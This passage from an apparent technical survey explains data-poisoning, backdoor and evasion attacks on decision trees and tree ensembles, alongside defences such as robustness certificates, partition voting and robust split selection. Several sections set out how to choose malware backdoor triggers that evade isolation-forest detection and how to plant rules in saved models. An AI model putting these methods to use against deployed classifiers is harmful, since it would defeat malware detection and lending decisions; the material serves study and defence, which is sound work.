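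A genuine duplicate changes this count. If another training row has the same features as the target and the true label, no test can separate it from the copy. Suppose there are c copies and d genuine duplicates, and each tree contributes the share of each label in its leaf, as in the scikit-learn program that Alparslan used. If the trees that draw none of these rows predict correctly, the wrong label's average share is about

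c/(c + d) × (1 − e^−(c + d))

The second factor is the probability that a tree draws at least one of the rows. The share is 0.63 with one copy and no duplicate. One duplicate lowers it to 0.43, which is usually enough to stop the attacker from changing the prediction, but a second copy raises it back to 0.63.

The experiment's results fit this formula. In the forest, one copy changed the prediction for all but 16 targets, and each of those 16 had a genuine duplicate. On the banknote dataset, where no target had more than three duplicates, four copies changed the prediction for every target. On the mammography dataset, where one target had 708 duplicates, even five copies failed to change the prediction for 14 per cent of the targets.

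A minimum leaf size also protects the target, because the copy then has to share its leaf with other rows. Suppose each leaf holds exactly the minimum number of rows, counting repeated draws, and the other rows in the target's leaf have the true label. A tree then votes wrongly only if its sample contains the planted rows at least twice when the minimum is three, or at least three times when it is five.

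| Minimum leaf size | Trees out of 100 that vote wrongly with one copy | With two copies | With three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 86 | 95 |
| 3 | 26 | 59 | 80 |
| 5 | 8 | 32 | 58 |

A minimum leaf size of three rows, which earlier research recommended for stability, would therefore stop an attacker who plants one copy but not one who plants two. A larger minimum requires the attacker to plant more rows, but it also makes the forest less able to learn real differences between small groups.

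CatBoost probably resisted better than the forest for a similar reason. At its default settings, each tree has at most 64 leaves, so with 2,400 training rows an average leaf holds at least 37, too many for one copy to dominate. But CatBoost trains 1,000 trees in sequence, each fitted to reduce the remaining error on the copy, so the model can still end up predicting the wrong label. If this explanation is right, small tables should be easier to attack because their leaves hold fewer rows. On the five datasets with fewer than 1,100 training rows, one copy flipped between 66 and 100 per cent of the targets, compared with 52 per cent over all 30 datasets.

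This attack exploits the tree's ability to memorise single examples in small leaves and does not depend on structural instability. Replacing a row deletes one and adds another, and together these changes move the gap between two splits by less than 4/n, the same limit as for one label flip. The bank's table has 1,000 applicants and a split margin of 0.02 at the root, so the root test stays the same. The tree only has to add a few tests near the bottom to separate the copy from its neighbours.

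Averaging over many trees therefore gives little protection. A single tree grown until its leaves are pure would predict the copy's label every time, and the forest still did so in 98.7 per cent of cases. Bagging limits the average effect of a randomly chosen row, but the attacker chooses a row that matters for one applicant. More data would not help, because the copy would be in 63 per cent of the bootstrap samples even if the table had a million rows. Training each tree on a random tenth of the data would help, because only about 10 trees in 100 would then see the copy, though each tree would have less to learn from.

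### How a tree learns a trigger

To plant a copy, the attacker must know the target case in advance. A backdoor does not require this because it works on any later case that contains the trigger.

Suppose a group near the bottom of the bank's tree contains 40 defaulters and two planted records, both for a loan of exactly 5,037 and labelled "repays". Two tests, one just below 5,037 and one just above it, put the planted records in their own leaf. Anyone who reaches this part of the tree and asks for 5,037 then gets the label "repays". Hardly any honest applicant asks for exactly that sum, so the bank sees no loss of accuracy.

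If another group contains only defaulters and no planted records, it is already pure, so the program does not add a test for 5,037 there and the trigger has no effect. The attacker therefore has to plant records in every part of the tree where the trigger should work, which usually takes more than one row.

### Backdoors in malware detectors

In malware detection, attackers can add training files but can't choose their labels, which come from antivirus programs. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that attackers can still plant a backdoor. The attacker puts a trigger into harmless programs and submits them. The antivirus programs correctly label them harmless, and the detector learns to associate the trigger with harmless software. The attacker later puts the same trigger into malware so that the detector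 will classify it as harmless.

The trigger was a set of values for a few features of the file, such as its size. Severi and colleagues chose influential features using SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction into contributions from each feature. SHAP works with many kinds of model, so they could use the same attack on trees and neural networks.

They tested the attack on LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, with 600,000 training files and 2,351 features per file. The trigger used eight features, and 1 per cent of the training files contained it. In the most effective version, the poisoned model detected less than 3 per cent of the malware that contained the trigger and that the clean model had recognised. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the attack.

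Real programs are harder to manipulate than lists of features, because many changes would break the program or affect other features. Severi and colleagues found 17 features that they could set directly in Windows programs. With only these features and the same share of planted files, the two more aggressive versions of the attack still reduced detection to between 56 and 59 per cent. In tests, all the altered harmless programs kept their labels, but only 61 to 66 per cent of the altered malware still worked as malware. An attacker could use only the files that still worked.

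Random forests were also vulnerable. Severi and colleagues used a trigger of 30 features to attack a forest that detects malicious PDF files. When 1.5 per cent of the training files contained the trigger, the forest detected on average only 21 per cent of the malicious files with it. The results varied widely when they planted fewer files, possibly because the dataset had only 10,000 files.

### Can the defender find the planted files?

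The aggressive versions of the attack use values that few genuine files share, so the training data contains little evidence against the false association. These values also make the planted files stand out. Severi and colleagues searched for them with an isolation forest, which builds random trees and flags examples that take only a few tests to separate from the rest. It found all 6,000 planted files. Removing the flagged files restored detection to 99 per cent but also discarded about 11,000 genuine harmless files.

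A third version copies combinations of values that already occur together in harmless programs. The isolation forest found only 204 of these 6,000 files. But this version was weak with the 17 realistic features, since the detector still caught 83 per cent of malware with the trigger.

More recent work suggests that the hidden version is more dangerous. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, kept the trigger's features fixed and changed only how the attacker chose the features' values. They trained LightGBM on two collections of Windows files, from 2018 and 2024, and planted the trigger in 1 per cent of the training files. The table shows the share of previously detected malware that evaded detection, and the share of training files containing the trigger that an isolation forest found.

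| How the attacker chose the values | 2018: malware that escaped | 2018: planted files found | 2024: malware that escaped | 2024: planted files found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Combinations common in harmless files | 87% | 0% | 72% | 3% |
| Values with little influence that also occur together | 79% | 1% | 99% | 10% |

The rare values gave the strongest attack, but a defender who ran the isolation forest before training would remove every planted file. The third method was almost as strong on the 2024 files, and the isolation forest left about 90 per cent of its planted files in place. Its results on the 2018 files varied considerably over three runs, so 79 per cent is a rough estimate.

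In all these results, the attacker planted the trigger in harmless files that resemble malware. When the attacker instead chose harmless files at random, only 16 per cent of malware escaped detection on the 2024 data with a trigger that used rare values, compared with 99 per cent in the table. Utomo and colleagues attribute the difference to malware-like files being closer to the boundary between the classes. The difference also fits the loan example, where the trigger works only in groups that contain planted records, because a harmless file that resembles malware is more likely to reach the same groups as the malware the attacker wants to hide.

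Utomo and colleagues changed the recorded features without building working programs, so real attacks may succeed less often than they report. Better defences may also find more of the planted files. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) look for dense clusters in selected features and isolate the suspicious clusters step by step. They report that this mitigates clean-label attacks on both boosted trees and neural networks while keeping the model useful.

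### Backdoors in other tables

The attack is easier if the attacker can also change labels. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) tested this in *CatBack* on five tables, including bank marketing and credit card fraud. They added the trigger to 1 per cent of the training rows and gave those rows the label they wanted. XGBoost then gave that label to 93 to 100 per cent of cases with the trigger, depending on the table and the label. Its accuracy on clean cases fell by at most about 0.6 percentage points.

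Tajalli and colleagues' method uses gradients to adjust the trigger, which does not work directly on trees, so they designed the trigger on a neural network and used the resulting data to train XGBoost. With 2 per cent of the rows changed, a simple trigger made of random values within each feature's normal range worked at least as well against XGBoost on all five tables. The adjusted trigger had a clearer advantage against some of the neural networks.

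A bank that discovers a backdoor may be able to remove it without retraining the whole model, if it knows which rows the attacker planted. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) describes a way to add or delete the influence of particular training rows in boosted trees that have already been trained. In one test, adding rows with a trigger to a clean model gave the backdoor a success rate of 100 per cent. Deleting their influence returned the rate to the clean model's level.

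### Writing a rule into the model

An attacker with access to the saved model can plant a rule without changing the training data. Huang, Zhao and Huang (2020), in *Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, study rules of the form "if these features lie in these ranges, predict this label". Such a rule can be a backdoor, but it can also be useful, for example when a doctor wants to add medical knowledge that a small dataset lacks.

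*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tool based on this work that can plant a rule either by adding training examples that follow the rule until the model learns it, or by editing the saved trees directly. In the bank's tree, an attacker could replace a "defaults" leaf with a test that sends applicants for a loan of 5,037 to a new "repays" leaf. This edit needs no retraining, so a perfectly stable learning method would not prevent it. The bank could detect the edit by comparing the saved file with a trusted copy, but that comparison would not reveal a rule that the model had learned from poisoned data.

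The same tool can search a model for planted rules, but searching is harder than planting. In the journal version of the paper, Huang and Zhao show that the time needed to plant a rule grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. To find a rule, they translate the trees into logical conditions and use a solver to search for feature values that satisfy them. This is an NP computation, so it may become very slow on large models. Their result does not rule out a faster way to find rules in particular models.

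A planted rule is harder to find in a forest than in a single tree. In a single tree, every rule is a path to a leaf, so a program can list them all in one pass, although a person might not recognise the planted one. In a forest of 100 trees, the trigger may change a few tests in each tree, and the wrong label appears only when the trees' votes are added up. A program that checks one tree at a time can therefore miss the rule, and the number of leaf combinations it would otherwise have to check grows very quickly with the number of trees.

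## Can a prediction be shown to be safe from poisoned data?

A search for planted rows or rules finds only what its designers thought to look for. A bank might want stronger assurance, in the form of a proof that a particular applicant would have received the same answer however an attacker had used a limited number of training examples. Researchers call this a robustness certificate. The earlier bound on split margins is a simple example. If the margin at a node is above 4k/n, no k label flips can change the test there. But the bound covers only one node at a time and is often too cautious to help in small nodes. Later methods cover the whole path to a prediction.

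### Removing the suspects

Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, presented Antidote, a program that produces certificates for single trees. They assume that an attacker has added up to n examples to the training data and that nobody knows which ones. If T is the data the bank holds, the honest data could be any member of

Δₙ(T) = {T′ ⊆ T : |T \ T′| ≤ n}

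which contains every set left after removing at most n examples from T. A case x is robust if

L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x) for every T′ in Δₙ(T)

where L(T) is the tree that the learning procedure builds from T. The tests in the tree may change, as long as x keeps its label.

The prediction for one applicant may be robust while the prediction for the next is not. This robustness also applies only to data the bank has already collected, not to rows that someone might add later, because adding a row can affect a tree differently from removing one.

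Checking the definition directly would mean training a tree on every set in Δₙ(T), which would take too long for the same reason as trying every possible set of label flips.

### Thirteen points

Drews and colleagues illustrate a faster way with 13 points on a number line. The points at 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10 are white, and those at 0, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14 are black. A tree with one split tests whether x ≤ 10. Seven white and two black points go left, and four black points go right. A new point at 5 goes left, where most points are white, so the tree labels it white.

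If an attacker may have added up to two of the 13 points, there are 92 possible clean datasets: one with nothing removed, 13 with one point removed and 78 with two removed. A short calculation can replace training a tree on each of them.

The test stays at 10 after any two points are removed. Multiplying each group's Gini impurity by its size and adding the results gives a total that ranks the splits in the same order as the weighted impurity. The split at 10 has a total of about 3.11, and removing points can never raise it. Every split at 7 or below still has a total of at least 3.43 after any two removals. The other splits can at best tie with the split at 10, and only when they divide the remaining points in the same way.

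The left leaf starts with seven white points out of nine. Removing two white points lowers the white share to 5/7, and removing the two black points raises it to 1. The share always stays within this range, so all 92 trees classify the point at 5 as white.

The check must cover the split as well as the count of points in the leaf. With four suspects, at least three white points would remain in the leaf against at most two black ones, so white would keep its majority there. But if the attacker added the points at 7, 8, 9 and 10, the split without them would be at 3, and the point at 5 would go right, where all the points are black.

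### How Antidote reaches a verdict

Antidote runs the learning procedure once on a description of all the possible datasets. Computer scientists call this technique abstract interpretation.

1. Start with the full training data and allow for up to n missing examples.
2. For each candidate split, calculate a range that contains its score for every possible choice of missing examples.
3. Find the split whose highest possible score is lowest, and discard every split that must score worse than that.
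4. For each remaining split, keep the examples on the same side as x, again allowing for up to n missing ones.
5. Repeat until the tree reaches its maximum depth, then calculate a range for each label's share of the remaining examples.
6. Certify the prediction if one label's lowest possible share is above every other label's highest possible share.

The program follows only the path that x takes, so it never has to represent a whole tree.

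A certificate is reliable because the computed ranges always contain the true ones, though they may be wider. If no other label can win within the computed ranges, none can win within the true ones. For example, if removing the planted copy in the previous section's copied-row attack changes the target's label, Antidote will not certify the prediction, even for n = 1.

A failure to certify is much weaker evidence, because ranges that are too wide can make a safe prediction look doubtful. The published formulas are too loose even for the 13 points. To calculate the maximum impurity on the left of the split at 10, they combine a white share of 1 with a black share of 2/7, which cannot occur together. They then multiply the result by nine points, although the white share can reach 1 only if two of those points are missing. This gives the split at 10 a maximum total of 5.14, when the true maximum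 is 3.11. For the split at 3, the formulas give a minimum total of 1.71, when the true minimum is 3.75. Because the calculated ranges overlap, the program has to keep the split at 3 as a candidate. The point at 5 is on the right side of that split, where black could win, so the program cannot certify it, although all 92 trees agree.

Antidote also fails when it runs out of memory or exceeds a time limit, which was one hour in the experiments.

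### What it could certify

The largest tests used 13,007 training images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7. Drews and colleagues tried to certify predictions for 100 test digits, using trees of depth 2 that classified 97.6 per cent of the test images correctly. They succeeded for 38 digits when allowing for up to 64 suspect training examples, about half a per cent of the training data. Each proof took about 800 seconds on average, while checking the same property directly would have required building more than 10¹⁷⁴ trees. The experiment does not show whether an attack exists for the other 62 digits.

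The running time rises steeply with tree depth. On a version of the images with only black and white pixels, again with 64 suspects, the average time was 0.3 seconds at depth 1, 0.5 at depth 2, 32 at depth 3 and 933 at depth 4. These times are for the more precise version of the program, which tracks each possible split separately. A faster version merges the possibilities after each split. At depth 3 it took 0.7 seconds but certified only 15 digits, compared with 52 for the precise version.

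Features with many values also require more computation. A black-and-white pixel allows one test, while a grey one can allow up to 255, and missing examples can change where the program places the thresholds. With grey pixels at depth 3, every run of the precise version exceeded the one-hour limit, even when suspect examples made up only 0.05 per cent of the data. A bank's table is closer to the grey images, because incomes, debts and ages also have many values.

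Adding a level to a tree can sometimes make its predictions easier to certify. On the small Iris dataset of flower measurements, Antidote could certify few predictions at depth 1, because one leaf held two species in equal numbers and a single training example could decide which one it predicted. A second test separated the two species and made the predictions more stable.

### Flipped labels and missing rows

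Antidote's guarantee covers only attacks that add training examples. It does not cover the Timber attack, which flips labels, because removing a mislabelled row does not restore the correct one.

In the 13-point example, the new point at 5 is still labeled white after any three training points are removed. But suppose an attacker had changed the labels at 7, 8 and 9 from black to white. A tree trained on the original labels would split at 3 and label the new point black. A certificate against three added examples therefore doesn't protect against three flipped labels.

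*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extends Antidote to flipped labels, missing rows and combinations of these with added rows. If *c* of the *m* examples in a leaf are white, *l* flips can put the white share anywhere from (*c* − *l*)/*m* to (*c* + *l*)/*m*, within the limits of 0 and 1. If *a* rows are missing, restoring them can put the share anywhere from *c*/(*m* + *a*) to (*c* + *a*)/(*m* + *a*). For the leaf with seven white points out of nine, two flips give a range from 5/9 to 1, and two missing rows give a range from 7/11 to 9/11. The second range holds whatever feature values the missing rows had, so the program can cover an infinite number of datasets.

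The table shows the percentage of test cases that the extended program certified against label flips.

| Data | Training rows | Tree depth | 0.1% flipped | 0.2% flipped | 0.4% flipped | 1% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 1,262 | 1 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 |
| Repeat offending (COMPAS) | 4,629 | 1 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Adult income | 32,561 | 2 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | out of memory |

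Flipping 0.1 per cent of the labels changes one label in the drug data and about 32 in the income data. Meyer and colleagues attribute the low rates on COMPAS to the data. Even the best first split leaves an impurity of 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5, so relatively few flips can change a leaf's majority.

With 0.5 per cent of the labels in doubt, the program certified 9.3 per cent of the COMPAS cases as safe. Meyer and colleagues also flipped labels at random 10,000 times and found changed predictions for only four of 100 test cases. That leaves about 87 in 100 neither proved safe nor shown to be vulnerable. Four is probably an underestimate, because random flips rarely include the most damaging combinations, and they call for better ways of finding these.

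Certification rates also differed by race and sex. With 0.4 per cent of the COMPAS labels in doubt, the program certified 50.4 per cent of predictions for White women, 38.8 per cent for White men and none for Black people. More predictions for Black people also changed in the random tests, so loose ranges are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Deeper trees again did worse. With 0.1 per cent of the COMPAS labels in doubt, the rate fell from 71.5 per cent at depth 1 to 34.0 per cent at depth 3. The program has to assume that all the flipped labels could be in the group it is examining. If the first test splits the data in half, flipping 0.1 per cent of all the labels could change 0.2 per cent of the labels in either half.

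A certified label can still be wrong. For example, a tree's rejection of a reliable applicant is robust if the tree would reject them whatever the attacker had changed.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

Antidote checks one prediction at a time without changing the learning procedure. Other methods change the training to make it easy to calculate a certificate, which is a proof that a prediction is safe from poisoned data. Bagging with half-size samples is a poor basis for a certificate because an attacker who picks the right row can affect half the trees.

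*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) divides the training data into parts that share no rows, trains one model on each part and takes a majority vote. A hash, a fixed calculation on the row itself, decides which part each row joins. If assignment depended on the row's position in the file instead, an attacker could insert one row at the top and shift all the others into different parts.

An added or deleted row affects only one part and can therefore change at most one vote. Each changed vote can reduce the leading label's lead by two, since that label loses a vote and its rival gains one. With v₁ votes for the leading label and v₂ for the runner-up, the prediction is safe from k changes if

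v₁ − v₂ > 2k

Suppose 50 trees vote on an applicant, 40 for "repays" and 10 for "defaults", and each change to the training data can flip at most one tree's vote. After 14 changes the vote is at worst 26 to 24, and the applicant still gets the loan. A fifteenth change could produce a tie. Calculating this limit requires no extra training, and the limit holds even if the attacker knows every row of the data and chooses the changes.

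The number of votes one change can affect depends on the hash. The version in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) calculates the hash from the features and the label, so flipping a label can move a row from one part to another and change two votes. The 40 to 10 vote would then be safe from only seven flips. If the hash ignores the label, the row stays in the same part and the vote is safe from 14 flips. Replacing a row can also affect two parts.

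However, each model learns from very little data. If the bank divides its 1,000 applicants into 50 parts, each tree sees about 20 of them. Even a unanimous vote among 50 trees is safe from at most 24 changes. Using 200 parts would raise this limit to 99 but leave each tree with about five applicants, so the trees would probably make more mistakes and disagree more often.

The Lethal Dose Conjecture suggests that no other defence can avoid this trade-off. Under the conjecture, a learner that needs m clean examples to predict a case accurately can tolerate at most N/m poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. Voting among models trained on parts of size m comes close to that limit if the models make the best possible use of their data. The conjecture has no general proof, so a much better defence may still exist.

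Published results vary widely with the difficulty of the task. *Deep Partition Aggregation* certified at least half of the test images of handwritten digits against more than 500 added or deleted training images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, the figure was nine. A variant designed for label flips certified at least half of the photographs against more than 300 flips. These results are for images, so they do not show how well trees would do on a bank's tabular data.

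*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets the training sets overlap in a controlled way. For example, the bank could divide its data into 100 pieces and send each piece to two of 100 trees. Each tree still learns from about 20 applicants, and a changed row can affect two votes out of 100, the same share as one out of 50. But some pieces go to one tree that votes for the leading label and one that already votes against it. Changing a row in such a piece can remove only one vote from the leading label, so a certificate that accounts for this can cover more changes.

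Other methods draw the training sets at random, so their guarantees hold only with high probability. But a vote among models trained on fixed parts of the data gives a certain guarantee if the training of each model involves no randomness. A later version of *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* is therefore too broad when it states that defences that change the training method are in general probabilistic.

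Voting certificates also apply to backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that these certificates assume the attacker cannot succeed by altering the input alone. The bank can count the votes for an application that contains the trigger, and if the lead is large enough, the planted rows did not change the result. A model trained on clean data might still misjudge the altered application, but that would be an evasion attack.

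This guarantee does not extend to large backdoors, however. Severi and colleagues planted 6,000 files among 600,000 in their malware experiments. A vote can be guaranteed safe from 6,000 changes only if the winning class leads by more than 12,000 votes, which would take more than 12,000 models, each trained on fewer than 50 files.

### Defences without a guarantee

Some defences aim to reduce the damage without proving anything about individual predictions. Calzavara and colleagues tried two of them against Timber.

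Label repair compares each training example with its 4, 8 or 12 nearest neighbours. If a large enough share of the neighbours have the same label, the program gives that label to the example. This corrects isolated errors, but it can also overwrite the correct label of an unusual example. In the earlier example of ten borrowers, the only low-income borrower who repaid could be recorded as a defaulter.

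The other defence, hash-based bagging, uses hashes to draw between 5 and 40 subsets of the data, each containing between 2.5 and 20 per cent of the rows. It trains a separate forest on each subset and combines their predictions by vote. For both defences, Calzavara and colleagues chose the settings with the highest F1 score on validation data, to show the best result a defender could achieve. The table gives F1 scores with 10 per cent of the training labels flipped.

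| Data | Before the attack | After Timber, no defence | With label repair | With hash-based bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast-Cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The remaining loss, averaged over the full attack and the early-stopping version, was 0.17 with label repair and 0.16 with bagging. Each defence reversed about half of the loss the attacks caused. Both worked best on Breast-Cancer, where the classes are so easy to separate that a tree with a single split reaches an F1 score of 0.95.

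Label repair depends on most neighbours having correct labels. On Musk2, the attack had relabelled two thirds of the musk molecules, which probably left many of their neighbours mislabelled too. The flips were chosen to damage an undefended forest, but an attacker who expected label repair could flip groups of neighbouring examples together, so that the wrong labels match those around them.

The voting certificate cannot cover attacks this large. Even with 40 subsets that shared no rows, a unanimous vote would be safe from at most 19 changes, and the attacker flipped about 45 labels on Breast-Cancer and more than 500 on Musk2. Bagging restored the full F1 score on Breast-Cancer, but this experimental result does not guarantee protection against other choices of 45 flips.

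In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, Anisetti and colleagues also tested hash-based bagging on forests. Calzavara and colleagues report that those forests still lost performance despite this defence. Anisetti and colleagues flipped many labels at random, so their results do not show how well the defence would work against fewer, carefully chosen flips.

### Where the number of suspects comes from

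Every certificate depends on an assumption about how many examples an attacker could have changed, and in what way. If the bank certifies a decision against 10 added rows and the attacker added 11, the guarantee no longer applies. Meyer and colleagues note that the right assumption depends on where the data came from and how they reached the training set. The bank could record who supplied each row, who labelled it and who changed it later.

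Narrowing down which labels might be wrong can greatly increase the share of predictions that can be certified. Meyer and colleagues allowed for errors in up to 0.4 per cent of the COMPAS labels. They certified 20.6 per cent of predictions when any label could be wrong, and 50.5 per cent when only the positive labels of Black people could be wrong. They chose this group to represent the effect of heavier policing. The higher rate is valid only if all the other labels are correct.

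If the records identify the suspect rows exactly, the bank may not need Antidote. With 10 known suspects among 1,000 rows, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible honest datasets, so the bank can train a tree on each one and compare the predictions. If all 10 rows came from one account and are either all honest or all planted, retraining once without them is enough. Retraining also works for forests and boosted trees, which Antidote does not cover, and it avoids the loose ranges that can leave a case undecided.

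Provenance checks help less when the records are easy to forge or when almost anyone can contribute. On a platform that collects malware samples, knowing that a stranger submitted a file does not show whether it contains a trigger. There could then be thousands of suspect files, while Antidote handled at most 192 suspect records in the digit example.

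## What can an attacker do to a tree that is already trained?

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input to a trained tree, such as an application to a bank, to change the tree's output. Careful records of where each training row came from do not protect against this. The output stays constant between thresholds and jumps when an input crosses one, so a tiny edit to an input near a threshold can change its label.

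### The cheapest edit

Suppose the bank's finished tree has two tests. The first checks income, and applicants who earn more than 30 thousand a year get the label "repays". The second checks the debt of everyone else, who get "repays" if they owe at most 5 thousand and "defaults" if they owe more.

The tree labels an applicant who earns 29.8 and owes 9 (both in thousands) "defaults". Two leaves carry the other label. The applicant can reach one by reporting an income just above 30, a change of slightly more than 0.2, or the other by reporting a debt of 5, a change of 4. The smallest edit is therefore to add about 200 to the reported income. For someone who earns 20 and owes 9, the debt edit is smaller, because the income would have to rise by more than 10.

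These answers assume that a thousand of income costs the applicant as much to falsify as a thousand of debt. If the bank checks payslips but takes the applicant's word on debts, the cheapest edit for the first applicant is 4. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, therefore define the attacker's problem with a cost that the analyst can choose:

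minimise d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x)

Here x is the true input, x′ the altered one, c the model's label and d the size of the edit. The size is measured in one of four ways: the number of features changed, the sum of the changes, the straight-line distance between x and x′, or the largest change to any one feature.

The smallest change to an input that alters a single tree's prediction is easy to find. Each leaf accepts a fixed range of values for every feature, so a program can go through the leaves with a different label, calculate how far each feature would have to move to reach each one, and keep the smallest total change. A tree with 1,000 leaves needs fewer than 1,000 of these short calculations.

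### Why large ensembles are harder to search

In an ensemble, the label depends on the sum of many trees' outputs, and an edit that helps the attacker in one tree may work against the attacker in another. If 100 trees have eight leaves each, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of leaves, although most of them are impossible for any single input.

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether any input receives a given label is NP-complete for such ensembles. They did this by turning a known hard puzzle into trees. Solving the puzzle means setting many variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. Each condition becomes one small tree. With 13 conditions, a tree adds 1 to the total if its condition holds and subtracts 13 if it fails. The total is 13 when all the conditions hold and at most 12 − 13 = −1 otherwise,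 so any input with a positive total solves the puzzle.

That proof covers the worst case, and ensembles learned from real data may be easier to attack. An ensemble's output depends only on which thresholds each value falls between, so a program can represent each test by a variable that is 0 or 1. It then requires that an income below 30 also be below 40, that each tree end in exactly one leaf, that this leaf agree with the tests, and that the ensemble's total change sign. This is a mixed-integer linear program, and a standard solver can find the smallest edit that meets all these constraints.

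Kantchelian and colleagues applied this search to seven models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, using 100 test images that all seven classified correctly. The boosted trees and the random forest misclassified at most 0.25 per cent of the full test set, but the edits needed to make them misclassify an image were the smallest of any model on all four measures of edit size. For two of the other models, a neural network and a support vector machine, the search was only approximate and may have missed smaller edits. The search was exact for the linear models, and they still withstood larger edits than the trees.

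The same study tested a way to harden the boosted trees. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program altered up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image to mislead the current model, then added the altered images to the training data with their correct labels. The hardened model was the most robust of all the models when the size of an attack was measured by the number of pixels changed. By the other three measures, it was easier to evade than the original. A bank that trains its model against applicants who heavily falsify one or two entries could likewise become more exposed to those who slightly falsify every entry.

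### Choosing splits that are hard to cross

Adding altered examples leaves the choice of split as it was. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, changed that choice. Suppose an attacker can move any feature by up to ε. At a threshold η, every training example with a value between η − ε and η + ε could end up on either side. The program scores the split by the worst arrangement of those examples and picks the split whose worst case is best. In terms of impurity, it chooses the feature j and threshold η that minimise

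R(j, η) = max I(left, right)

where I is the weighted impurity and the maximum covers every way of placing the nearby examples on the two sides.

In a hypothetical set of 80 past borrowers, half defaulted. The test "income at most 30" sends 10 repayers and 35 defaulters left, and 30 repayers and 5 defaulters right. Fifteen of the defaulters on the left earn just under 30, and no one else's income is near 30. The test "debt at most 5" sends 28 repayers and 10 defaulters to one side and 12 repayers and 30 defaulters to the other, and no one's debt is near 5.

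| Test | Weighted Gini impurity as recorded | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Income at most 30 | 0.302 | 0.467 |
| Debt at most 5 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

An ordinary program splits on income. If the 15 defaulters all claim slightly more than they earn, the right side has 30 repayers and 20 defaulters, and the test separates the classes poorly. The robust program splits on debt, which is less accurate on honest data, but no small edit helps the attackers.

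Checking every arrangement at every candidate threshold would take too long for boosted trees, so Chen and colleagues check only four: no examples cross the threshold, all the nearby examples go left, all go right, or all swap sides. The table gives some of their results. For each attacked case, the exact search found the smallest successful edit. The edit size is the largest change that edit makes to any feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over those cases.

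| Data | Model | Edit needed, ordinary → robust | Accuracy, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | One tree | 0.173 → 0.463 | 0.942 → 0.948 |
| Diabetes | One tree | 0.060 → 0.203 | 0.747 → 0.688 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 1,000 boosted trees | 0.064 → 0.315 | 0.998 → 0.997 |
| cod-rna | 80 boosted trees | 0.034 → 0.054 | 0.965 → 0.880 |
| ijcnn1 | 60 boosted trees | 0.031 → 0.037 | 0.980 → 0.959 |

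On the digits, the attacker needs an edit almost five times as large, and the model loses almost no accuracy. On cod-rna, the required edit grows only modestly, and the model loses more than eight percentage points of accuracy. The method works best when the data have a wide gap in which to place a threshold, as with the nearly black and white pixels of a digit.

Such figures depend on the attack used. On the ordinary digit model, a faster, approximate attack found edits averaging 0.168, while the exact search found edits of 0.064. Testing only with the faster attack would have made the model seem more than twice as robust as it was.

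### Later robust trees

*Robust Decision Trees* assumes that everyone may alter every feature by the same amount. This doesn't fit loan applications, where people who expect a refusal have a reason to lie, reliable applicants gain nothing by looking like defaulters, and nobody can easily change their age. *Treant* (2019) lets the user write rules that describe an attacker with these motives and limits. When it splits the training data at a node, it places each example the attacker could move on the side where that example does the most damage, so the tests further down the tree also take the attack into account. Training is slow because the program has to solve an optimisation problem for each split.

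Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, give a formula for the worst-case Gini impurity of a split when there are two classes. The formula works because the impurity depends only on how many examples of each class land on each side of the split, and it has a single peak or ridge as those numbers vary. Their program, GROOT, therefore doesn't have to try the possible arrangements one by one. It also lets the user specify how far each feature can move, which class attacks, and what share of that class will try to. GROOT ran about a hundred times faster than Treant.

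One study compared four ways of training trees of depth 4 on 14 datasets, then let an attacker change every feature by up to 0.1. The table shows accuracy after the attack for four of the datasets.

| Data | Ordinary tree | Chen's rule | GROOT | Treant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.341 | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.926 |
| Spambase | 0.340 | 0.843 | 0.874 | 0.837 |
| Sonar | 0.049 | 0.336 | 0.432 | 0.500 |
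| Blood transfusion | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.762 |

GROOT and Treant improved on ordinary trees by an average of about 21 percentage points across all 14 datasets. On the blood transfusion data there was nothing to gain, which Vos and Verwer attribute to features whose values lie far apart. On the sonar data, even the best tree was wrong half the time under attack.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compared eight methods on six datasets. The largest differences were in records of online payment fraud.

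| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
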